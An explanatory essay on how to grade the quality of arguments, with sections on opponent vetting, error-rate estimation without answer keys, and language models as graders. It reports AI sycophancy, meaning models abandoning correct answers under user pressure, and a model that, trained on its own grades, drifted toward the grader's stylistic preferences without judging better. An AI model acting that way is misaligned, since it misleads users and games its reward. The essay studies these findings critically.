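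Van Inwagen prefers an audience of neutral agnostics, which for Hanna means people who don't initially think either position more likely to be true. Such people are hard to find, and van Inwagen remarks that most of the agnostics he has talked to think God's existence pretty improbable. In *Arguing about Gods*, the philosopher Graham Oppy says that on a perennially controversial question, a successful argument is one that *ought* to persuade everyone who hasn't yet accepted its conclusion. This standard prevents stubborn opponents from vetoing a good argument, but someone still has to do the grader's job of deciding when they ought to have been persuaded.

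The social media platform X is a large-scale example of how requiring agreement between opponents can block accurate corrections. Its users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. Until March 2022, a majority could get a note published. Since then, a note has needed enough helpful ratings from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), notes about scams pass easily because both sides recognise fraud. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report on election misinformation in which 74% of the accurate corrections never got enough agreement to be published.

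*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant association between ambiguity and support from both sides in any of four datasets, although one might expect vague statements to do well under a rule that rewards such support, since each side can read them its own way.

A stress test can partly avoid this problem by asking opponents narrower questions. A meat-eater who rejects the premise about taste can still say whether the conclusion would follow if the premise were true, and whether Rachels's argument is better than another argument for vegetarianism. Her answers would be enough to rank the two arguments, though she may have a tactical reason to praise the one she finds easier to rebut.

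### Briefing materials vetted by both sides

Organisers of deliberative polls, which are very close to a stress test of political judgments, already ask opponents to check arguments. Fishkin and Luskin, the political scientists who designed the method, describe surveying a random sample of people before and after they deliberate on policy. Between the surveys, participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question competing experts and politicians.

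NORC's *America in One Room* describes a September 2019 poll that brought together 523 registered American voters for a weekend to discuss proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted a booklet of arguments for and against each proposal.

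Participedia's description of the vetting lists the kinds of people involved but not how they settled disagreements over an argument, which matters a good deal. If either side could strike out an argument, the surviving arguments passed something like the concession test. If each side kept its own favourites in exchange for letting the other do the same, the booklet is balanced but neither side conceded anything. If the advisory committee decided, its members acted as an expert panel.

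The incentives also suggest that vetting is better at removing false claims than at certifying strong arguments. A Democrat has good reason to object when a Republican's argument misstates a figure, but not when the argument is merely weak. The argument's quality then depends on the Republican experts, who want the most persuasive case they can get past the Democrats.

A Stanford question-and-answer document on a later poll about climate change includes the question of why participants should accept that the experts are neutral. The organisers reply that the experts and the groups vetting the materials are balanced, and that participants rate both the materials and the experts very highly. Those ratings show that participants trusted the materials but, like a pretest, can't show that the arguments in them were good.

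### Agreeing on materials before seeing the results

Scientists who disagree about a theory sometimes design an experiment together, a method called adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, describe one in full, including how they handled disputes. They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) noted that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

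The dispute was about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People often judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including feminists who aren't bank tellers. He expected the error to disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists". Daniel Kahneman accepted the new wording as a fair test and predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

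Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Some also made estimates for filler descriptions, such as "high school teachers".

| Average estimate | One filler item | No filler items | Five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

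Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed removing the filler, and the error vanished with his wording. Kahneman proposed adding more fillers, and the error returned. The two men still disagreed about the explanation. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports a later replication with 1,032 participants, and its results for the Linda problem supported the original finding.

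Under the protocol that came out of this, both sides agree on the study in advance and say how they would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter records those predictions, controls the data and resolves disputes over any further experiments. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other. So opponents can do without a neutral arbiter only as long as they agree.

In a stress test, a psychologist who thinks people respond to good reasons could choose the arguments together with one who thinks people are merely pliable. Neither could then decide after a disappointing result that the strong argument had been weak. But these two disagree about how readers will react, and they may agree about eating meat. For the concession test, the experimenter also needs people who disagree about eating meat.

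Opponents can also miss the same problem. In the first Linda experiment, both sides had agreed to the filler items. They suspected that the fillers had distorted the comparison only after a second story, about a man called James, produced no error. The filler for Linda had a lower average estimate than "feminists", while the one for James had a higher average than "artists", the corresponding item. Neither side had thought to check this beforehand, although both wanted a fair test.

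### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Statisticians instead use the pattern of agreement among graders to estimate how often each one is wrong, without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed such a method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

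Applied to arguments, their method could begin by treating the majority's verdict on each argument as correct and estimating each grader's error rate from how often they disagree with it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to graders who seem more accurate, and uses the new verdicts to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats these steps until the verdicts and error rates stop changing much.

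Two graders can be enough if they grade two batches of arguments with different proportions of strong ones. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for medical tests. Two tests have four possible pairs of results, whose proportions must add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six, which matches the number of unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of sick people in each population.

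Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. Without knowing who was ill, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates were very close to the results of another study, in which the same two tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture.

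With three graders, a single batch is enough, and the simplest case takes only a few lines of algebra. This version follows Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*. Write +1 when a grader calls an argument strong and −1 when she calls it weak. Suppose that half the arguments really are strong, that each grader is as likely to misjudge a strong argument as a weak one, and that the graders make their errors independently. For each grader, let

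a = 2 × accuracy − 1

A perfect grader has an a of 1, and one who tosses a coin has an a of 0.

Now multiply two graders' verdicts on the same argument. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the product depends only on their errors. Because the errors are independent, its average over many arguments is the product of the two a values. Suppose the averages are

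a₁ × a₂ = 0.24

a₁ × a₃ = 0.48

a₂ × a₃ = 0.32

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, so a₁ is 0.6. Then a₂ is 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, and a₃ is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. The graders are right 80%, 70% and 90% of the time.

The values −0.6, −0.4 and −0.8 fit the same equations, and would mean that the graders are right only 20%, 30% and 10% of the time. Ruling this out requires assuming that graders generally do better than chance.

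If the assumptions hold, an experimenter can also correct the responsiveness score D for grading errors without getting better grades, because a grader's errors multiply the true D by a. For example, if the first grader's labels give a D of 0.24, she can divide it by that grader's a of 0.6 to recover the true value of 0.40.

Opponents tend to misjudge strong arguments more often than weak ones, and supporters do the reverse, so the simplest case doesn't apply. Dawid and Skene's method can handle this by estimating separate error rates for strong and weak arguments, but it still requires the errors to be independent.

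### When every grader makes the same mistake

Suppose all three graders call an argument strong whenever the prose is fluent, and fluency has nothing to do with quality. They always agree, so all three average products are 1. The equations then give each grader an a of 1, which means perfect accuracy. But half the fluent arguments are weak and half the clumsy ones are strong, so the graders are right half the time.

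The method measures how well graders track whatever they have in common. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that under fairly general conditions this makes error rates look lower than they are. Spencer includes cases where researchers knew the truth and could check. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests:

| | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, actual | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual |
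|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

In another case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades. The method estimated that 2% of those with a D or an F had denied it when asked the first question, but according to university records, 26% had. A graduate who is embarrassed about a bad grade, or has forgotten it, can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

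With more graders, it is sometimes possible to detect shared errors. If four graders make independent errors, the average product for graders 1 and 2 times the average product for graders 3 and 4 must equal the average product for graders 1 and 3 times the average product for graders 2 and 4, because both equal a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄. Suppose graders 1 and 2 judge quality with 80% accuracy, while graders 3 and 4 reward fluency. Then the first figure is 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 and the second is 0 × 0 = 0, so the errors are not independent. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove a more general result for a "cartel" of graders who pursue a target of their own.

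The mismatch doesn't show which pair is judging quality. The two graders who reward fluency agree with each other more, so they look like the better pair. If all four reward fluency, both figures are 1 and the check doesn't detect the problem.

Medical statisticians can allow for shared errors when they know which tests are likely to share them, such as two blood tests that detect similar antibodies. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found large improvements in simulations where the model included the right connections between tests. But they warn that the usual measures of model fit are unreliable for discovering those connections. It is much harder to know which graders of moral arguments are likely to share errors.

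Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that this is a limit of the data. If there is no restriction on how graders' errors depend on one another, we can't learn anything about the true share of strong arguments from their verdicts alone. This is because the verdicts might be unrelated to quality, as with the fluency graders, and then any share from 0% to 100% is compatible with them.

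Information from outside the batch does help. Suppose we know from other arguments that a grader is right at least 90% of the time on strong ones and at least 90% on weak ones. If she calls half of a new batch strong, Chen and colleagues' bounds put the true share of strong arguments between 44% and 56%. But we can know her accuracy only if someone has already graded those other arguments correctly.

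### Errors that opponents share

Opponents help with errors that come from taking sides because those errors push their grades in opposite directions. In a simple model,

supporter's grade = quality + side bias + shared error

opponent's grade = quality − side bias + shared error

Suppose a grader's own side in the debate shifts a grade by 1 point, and fluent prose adds 2 points whichever side the grader is on. An experimenter has two arguments for the same conclusion, and the better one is less fluent.

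| | Quality | Supporter's grade | Opponent's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull argument | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fluent argument | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The two people's grades differ by 2 points on each argument, so the experimenter can see that they are taking sides. Averaging the grades would remove that bias. But both people rank the fluent argument higher, even though it is worse. The opponent is sincere in conceding that it is stronger, and nothing in the grades reveals the mistake.

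In the Nijmegen experiment, even the students who expected to sit the exam hardly ever mentioned the planted flaws. This gives little reason to hope that opponents will avoid mistakes of this kind by looking harder for flaws, though professional advocates would surely do better at spotting a bad statistic.

Opposing advocates may make the same mistake when it rests on a premise that neither side has reason to question. For example, experts from both American parties might undervalue an argument about immigration that rests on the interests of people who will never live in the United States, because neither party needs those people's votes. Choosing opponents who differ more would help if the experimenter knew which differences mattered, but rivalry alone doesn't guarantee different mistakes. People increasingly use language models as graders, but when Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested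 three from rival companies in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

An experimenter can remove a shared error she has thought of. If she suspects that fluent prose sways everyone, she can have one person write both arguments in the same style, so that fluency adds the same amount to each grade and doesn't affect the ranking. She can't do this for an error she shares with the graders and has never noticed.

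## Can language models or questions with known answers supply the grade?

Facts can expose an error even when all the graders share it, just as university records exposed the errors of the graduates who denied their bad grades. An experimenter can check arguments similarly by choosing questions with known answers and seeing which arguments lead towards the right ones.

Say she has a list of 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't. She can find a patient who swears by the drug for 90 of the working ones and 80 of the useless ones. She can find a large trial with a positive result for 80 of the working drugs and 5 of the useless ones. The likelihood ratio measures how far an argument should shift the odds that a drug works. It is about 1.1 (90/80) for the patient's story and 16 (80/5) for the trial, so the trial is the much stronger argument.

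These grades apply to kinds of argument over many cases. A patient's story is a poor reason to believe a drug works and a careful trial is a good one, even when the story turns out to be right or, in a few cases, the trial misleads. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make the same point about changes of mind. Whether someone should change an answer depends on the support available at the time, and credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer.

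### Pressure and evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran what amounts to a stress test with known answers on four small open language models, meaning models that anyone can download and study. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and numerical problems. There were four conditions:

- **Baseline.** The model answers the question and hears nothing more.
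- **Pressure.** The user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure.
- **Evidence.** The user supplies a reference note that supports the right answer.
- **User evidence.** The user supplies the same note but introduces it with "I think".

Ma and colleagues calculated two rates. The yielding rate measures pliability as the share of initially right answers that the model gave up under pressure. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected after reading the evidence.

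| Model | Gave up right answers under pressure | Corrected wrong answers on evidence | Corrected them on user evidence | Evidence minus pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% | −9.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% | +36.6 |

The last column is close to the responsiveness score D. By that measure, Qwen was fairly responsive and the two Llama models were worse than useless. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two rates come from different questions. Models are probably more confident in the answers they get right, so pressure might have moved them even more often on the questions they got wrong.

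The evidence also varied in strength. Models corrected 59% to 90% of their errors on three of the four sets of questions, but only 7% to 17% on the fourth, which covered misconceptions. Ma and colleagues built the notes for that set from Wikipedia pages, and some of those notes may not have settled the question. If so, the low rate reflects weak evidence more than the models' resistance to correction. An experimenter who knows the right answer still has to check that the argument she labels strong is strong.

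None of the notes supported a wrong answer either, so a model that copied whatever it found in a note would have had a perfect updating rate without weighing anything. To detect such copying, an experimenter would need to include notes that argue badly for wrong answers.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On the claims to verify, Llama-3.1 gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but the share of its errors that it corrected also fell, by 54 points with a reference note and 49 with the user's version. Training the same model to accept evidence on numerical problems made it update 15 points more often and give in to pressure 12 points more often. Training for both goals at once worked better, though every model still had at least one set of questions on which it didn't improve at both.

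Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in larger commercial models. They measured how often a model adopted an answer suggested by the user, and how often it adopted one from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the reliable source's answer 98% of the time, while the rates for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus looks far better on a test that only applies pressure, although its rates for the two sources differed by 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet.

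They also looked for a cause inside two small open models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and the researchers identified 1,000 that helped to produce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false beliefs. Setting those weights to zero made the models less sycophantic and hardly affected their general abilities, but it also made them less likely to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. A search for weights that help models update on reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000, while repeating the sycophancy search with new examples found 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviours therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

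This gives developers a practical reason to measure both rates, since training a model to resist pressure may simply make it stubborn. People may not respond the way models do.

### Do true answers win debates?

In AI debate, two language models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If so, the true side will tend to have the better arguments, and researchers can use questions with known answers to count how often judges pick that side.

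Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Roughly half the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Among people who judged alone, 41.3% chose the true statement before reading a debate and 57.6% did afterwards. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be wrong.

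Debate helped, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Suppose an experimenter let one such judge decide which side had the better argument, and the better argument was always on the true side. About 42% of the judge's grades would be wrong, which would shrink a true D of 0.40 to 0.06. The most accurate method, a vote that gave confident judges more weight, was right 65.3% of the time, which would still shrink D to 0.12.

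Presentation also affects verdicts. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rhetorical devices shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

Language models have a mixed record as judges. In Carro and colleagues' debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that model judges playing human characters reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

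Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven models discuss their verdicts, after instructing each model to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When all seven were copies of the same model, discussion mostly favored the majority's answer, and judges in the minority abandoned right answers 16.5% of the time but wrong ones only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

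### From facts to morals

An experimenter who needs grades for moral arguments could pick a grader with a good record on factual ones. She would be assuming that the grader makes mistakes about as often on both, which could be false for several reasons.

The grader may have scored well because it could answer the questions without the arguments. The commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested without assigned beliefs got 85% to 93% of the answers right before reading any debate. If the good arguments in a test all support true answers and the bad ones all support false answers, such a model can grade nearly all of them correctly by looking only at the conclusions. But a stress test on eating meat compares a strong and a weak argument for the same conclusion, and a model that looks only at conclusions would give both the same grade. If ties were broken by coin toss, its accuracy would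 fall from about 90% to 50%. The test with known answers should therefore include bad arguments for true answers and good arguments for false ones.

Debates on factual questions can also help a judge by supplying evidence the judge lacks. In many experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding the relevant evidence. This benefit has no obvious counterpart in moral debates, since someone who rejects Rachels's premise about taste usually isn't missing information from a passage.

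That premise is the hardest problem for transfer. Imagine a set of paired moral arguments in which the better argument has sounder facts or reasoning in 60% of pairs, and a more acceptable value premise in the other 40%. A grader with a 90% record on factual questions may well be right on 90% of the first group. If p is its accuracy on the second group, its overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × p = 0.54 + 0.4p

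This can range from 54% to 94%, and factual questions provide no information about p. An experimenter can narrow the range by using pairs with the same value premises, so that only facts and reasoning differ. She can then rely on the factual record, but her grades will cover only the part of the argument that opponents seldom dispute.

The indirect evidence gives little reason to assume transfer. When Shapira and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy, they found no consistent effect on models' tendency to overpraise users' work or endorse their moral views. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a range of argumentation tasks and tested them on tasks left out of training. Transfer was limited, though better on some tasks that involved reasoning or judging quality. Neither experiment tested a grader of factual arguments on moral ones.

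A model's verdict is hard to interpret when nobody knows the answer, as a set of debates on moral and contested questions shows. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asked four models 300 questions repeatedly, in different words, and kept the 145 that each of the four models answered consistently. It treated each model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated both sides of each question, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

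All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. But a separate grader, GPT-5-chat, rated their arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. It compared arguments that the same model had made for each side, without being told which side the model agreed with. The arguments against the model's view also tended to cite more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more effort, which may produce more elaborate arguments. That may be so, but the debate judge's own opinions could explain why debaters won when arguing for what they believed. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and speech orders, and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. If the debaters shared most of its opinions, they would usually have won those debates however well they argued. GPT-5-chat may have judged quality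 better than the debate judge did, or it may have mistaken elaboration for quality. On a factual question, the researchers could have checked which judge favoured the true answer.

### How a language model grades an argument

Despite these doubts, language models are attractive graders because they are cheap and can read thousands of arguments. Researchers often have them use a taxonomy that the computational linguist Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. It lists the fifteen qualities on which the Dagstuhl experts scored debate texts. One is overall quality, and the other fourteen fall under three headings.

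| Heading | Main quality | Narrower qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency: do acceptable, relevant premises give enough support? | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness: does the argument persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate tone, good order |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness: does the argument help to resolve the issue? | Whether the audience would accept it, whether it contributes to a resolution, whether it rebuts likely objections |

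Some of these criteria measure persuasiveness by definition. A grader who follows their wording will credit an argument for effectiveness because it persuades people, and again because the audience would accept it. An experimenter who wants to measure argument quality alone should ask only about logic, and perhaps about rebutting objections.

Scores on a scale tend to bunch together, so many researchers show the grader two arguments and ask which is better. They then turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that

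P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If argument A beats B 75% of the time, A is scored as three times as strong as B. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the strengths are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it ranks arguments by whatever the grader prefers, and a consistent preference for long words would also fit the formula.

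The usual way to validate such a grader is to compare its choices with those of people. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) did this for twelve open models, using 13,952 comparisons that crowd workers made among 1,271 arguments. The best model's agreement with the workers was 0.493 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how closely people would have agreed with one another, and some of the shortfall may be due to the workers rather than the model. The models' answers differed between repeated runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases.

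Counterarguments, which stress tests use, seem no easier for language models to grade. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had six more recent models grade 35 student counterarguments. Agreement with a teacher and fellow students was 0.33 for all but one of the models, on another scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this general alignment, which seems to overstate it.

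### Agreeing with people is not independence

Better models will no doubt agree with people more closely. But a crowd's ratings of arguments are a pretest, and a model that reproduces them perfectly will miss every flaw the crowd missed. Although the model isn't one of the people under test, it still grades arguments by what similar people prefer.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the guarantee is. Let r be the correlation between a grader's scores and the crowd's, and c the correlation between the crowd's scores and true argument quality. The grader's own correlation with quality can lie anywhere in the range

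r × c ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − c²)]

If r is as high as 0.9 and c is 0.5, the range is 0.45 ± 0.38, or 0.07 to 0.83, so the grader could be much better than the crowd or nearly worthless. We don't know c, because measuring it would require the independent grades we are looking for.

Validation against a crowd can even favour the wrong grader. If c is 0.5, a grader that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the crowd, lower than that of a grader that copied the crowd's mistakes. Replacing the crowd with experts raises c if they are better judges, but a perfect grader's correlation with them would still be limited to c.

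Sometimes researchers build human ratings into the grader. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) simulates how people change their minds, using a model trained on crowd ratings to give each argument a score s from 0 to 1. An argument in favour of a claim multiplies the odds of the claim by 1 + s × u, where u is how readily the simulated person accepts new evidence. With u set to 1, an argument that scores 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.8. The multiplier is used like a likelihood ratio, but it is based on how highly a crowd rated arguments of that sort, and Yang and colleagues don't present it as a calibrated likelihood. Crowd ratings may be the right input for simulating people, but using them to measure what ought to convince someone would be circular.

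Planted flaws make a better test, because the experimenter knows which version of an argument is worse without consulting a crowd. She can plant them in arguments about meat as easily as in arguments about medicine, which removes part of the transfer problem. But the test covers only the flaws she thinks to plant, and it can't settle whether a value premise is acceptable.

### Training a model on its own grades

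De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a language model's grades to train it. They reasoned that learning to argue well about moral dilemmas might also teach a model to judge them well.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program confirmed that in 156 of them, each of the two duties could be fulfilled alone but no action would fulfil both. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, argued each of these 156 from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

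For each dilemma and standpoint, the model wrote eight answers. It then graded them by comparing all 28 pairs on the Wachsmuth taxonomy, twice each, with the order reversed the second time. If its verdict depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to produce answers like the winners and penalized answers longer than the others in their group.

Before training, the researchers tested the model as a grader on 15,000 pairs of crowd-rated arguments, with a larger Gemma model for comparison. When the crowd clearly preferred one argument, the smaller model agreed 93.3% of the time and the larger one 95.0%. On close pairs, they agreed with the crowd 55.0% and 57.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

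These percentages leave out pairs on which a grader called a tie or changed its verdict when the arguments were shown in a different order. The small model failed to settle 33.5% of all pairs, and the large one 10.7%. Across all pairs, the small model picked the crowd's favourite about 52% of the time, and the large one about 72%. The close pairs may include the ones that matter most in a stress test, where one argument has a flaw that the crowd overlooked. On such a pair, agreeing with the crowd would not show that the grader had judged well.

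Asking about logic separately made little difference. Where either model had a firm overall preference, its judgments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic favored the other argument in at most 1.2% of pairs. As with the Dagstuhl experts, a single general impression may have determined the models' judgments on all three.

After training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the small model on dilemmas, requests for advice and fables that it had not seen in training:

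| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It was about as sycophantic as before, accepted users' assumptions more often, and scored 3.1 points lower on the fables, the only test with reference answers. That drop is small but probably not due to chance.

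The trained model also used "must" and "should" more and "because" and "though" less, which the grader may have been rewarding. Of the stylistic features that the grader significantly favoured or disfavoured, 82% shifted in the direction it preferred. The grader's overall verdicts on the model's own answers followed its dialectic verdicts most closely and its rhetoric verdicts least, so the change wasn't simply rhetoric replacing logic.

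The gain in consistency was also easy to get without training. When the researchers put four well-chosen examples in the original model's instructions, only 2.1% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas depended on the order, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Training made the model more consistent on dilemmas but less consistent as a grader, and the share of crowd-rated pairs it left unsettled rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

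The figures for framing come from the models' own grading, and they depend heavily on which model is the grader. When the small model graded its own original replies, 5.2% were marked as accepting the user's framing. When the larger Gemma model graded the same replies, the figure was 54.3%, about ten times as high, and it rose to 58.6% after training. Both models' grades show the problem getting worse.

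This is good evidence that agreement with a crowd, even at 93% on clear cases, doesn't make a grader safe to train on. We can conclude much less about whether better arguments lead to better judgments, because nobody established that the arguments got better. No human assessed the trained model's arguments, and the researchers had validated the grader only on arguments written by people. They also tried only one model size and never trained it against a fixed grader, although two training variants gave similar results.

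The training task did little to reward better judgment. The model argued from assigned standpoints, and its reward depended on how well it argued rather than on whether its verdict was right, so it could get better at arguing without getting better at judging the questions.

To separate the explanations, researchers could count how often the model's arguments contain a known kind of flaw, such as a step that doesn't follow, before and after training. If the flaws became rarer and the model still did worse on the fables, that would be evidence against the idea that improving arguments improves judgment. If the flaws were as common as before, the grader had been rewarding something other than argument quality.

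## When people reject an argument, does the fault lie with them or with the argument?

Psychologists and economists have been stress-testing an argument for the sure-thing principle since at least the 1970s. The statistician Leonard Savage included this rule for choosing under uncertainty in his 1954 theory of rational choice. Under the principle, if two options would bring the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. Many people who hear the argument reject it, and researchers still disagree about whether the people or the principle is at fault.

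### Savage breaks his own rule

The dispute goes back to a conference in Paris in 1952, where the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage some choices between lotteries. In the version that Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, risky option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
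| Second choice, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage took the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, as many people do. But in each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, so by his own principle he should have ignored them. The other eleven tickets pay the same in the second choice as in the first, so he should have chosen the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

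A little algebra gives the same result. Let u be the value a person puts on a prize, with u($0) = 0, and suppose she picks the option with the higher average value. If she takes the safe option in the first choice, then

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). If she takes the risky option in the second choice, the same inequality must run the other way. No values for the prizes can satisfy both.

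After working through the tickets, Savage switched to the safer option in the second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. In the first choice, the safe option guarantees a fortune, and someone who turned it down and drew ticket 1 would regret it bitterly. In the second, she will probably win nothing either way, so one more losing ticket hardly matters and she may as well try for the bigger prize.

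Savage's argument has three premises:

- In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options.
- Tickets that pay the same under both options should not affect the choice between them.
- The remaining tickets pay the same in both choices.
- So anyone who takes the safe option in one choice should take it in the other.

The table confirms the first and third premises. The second is the sure-thing principle, which Allais's defenders reject. They think the prize on tickets 12–100 matters because it determines whether drawing ticket 1 means missing a near-certain fortune or just losing like almost everyone else. As with Rachels's premise about taste, a grader can't judge this premise without taking sides, though they can check the rest of the argument.

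### Giving people the argument against their own choices

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people make choices like these. Those who had broken the principle then read Savage's argument against their choice, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's. Everyone then chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern, and many researchers took this as evidence that rationality does not require following it.

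In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out that this experiment had only 29 subjects, whose choices were hypothetical. The economists Humphrey and Kruse therefore repeated it with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück, using real money. Each participant made 32 choices, including the two repeated ones, and was paid for one of the 32, picked at random.

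Before reading an argument, 87 people obeyed the principle and 60 broke it. The 60 who broke it then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying it. The 87 who obeyed it read Allais's argument, and 31 of them switched to his pattern (safe, then risky), while 2 switched to the reverse pattern (risky, then safe). Afterward, 86 people obeyed the principle, one fewer than before.

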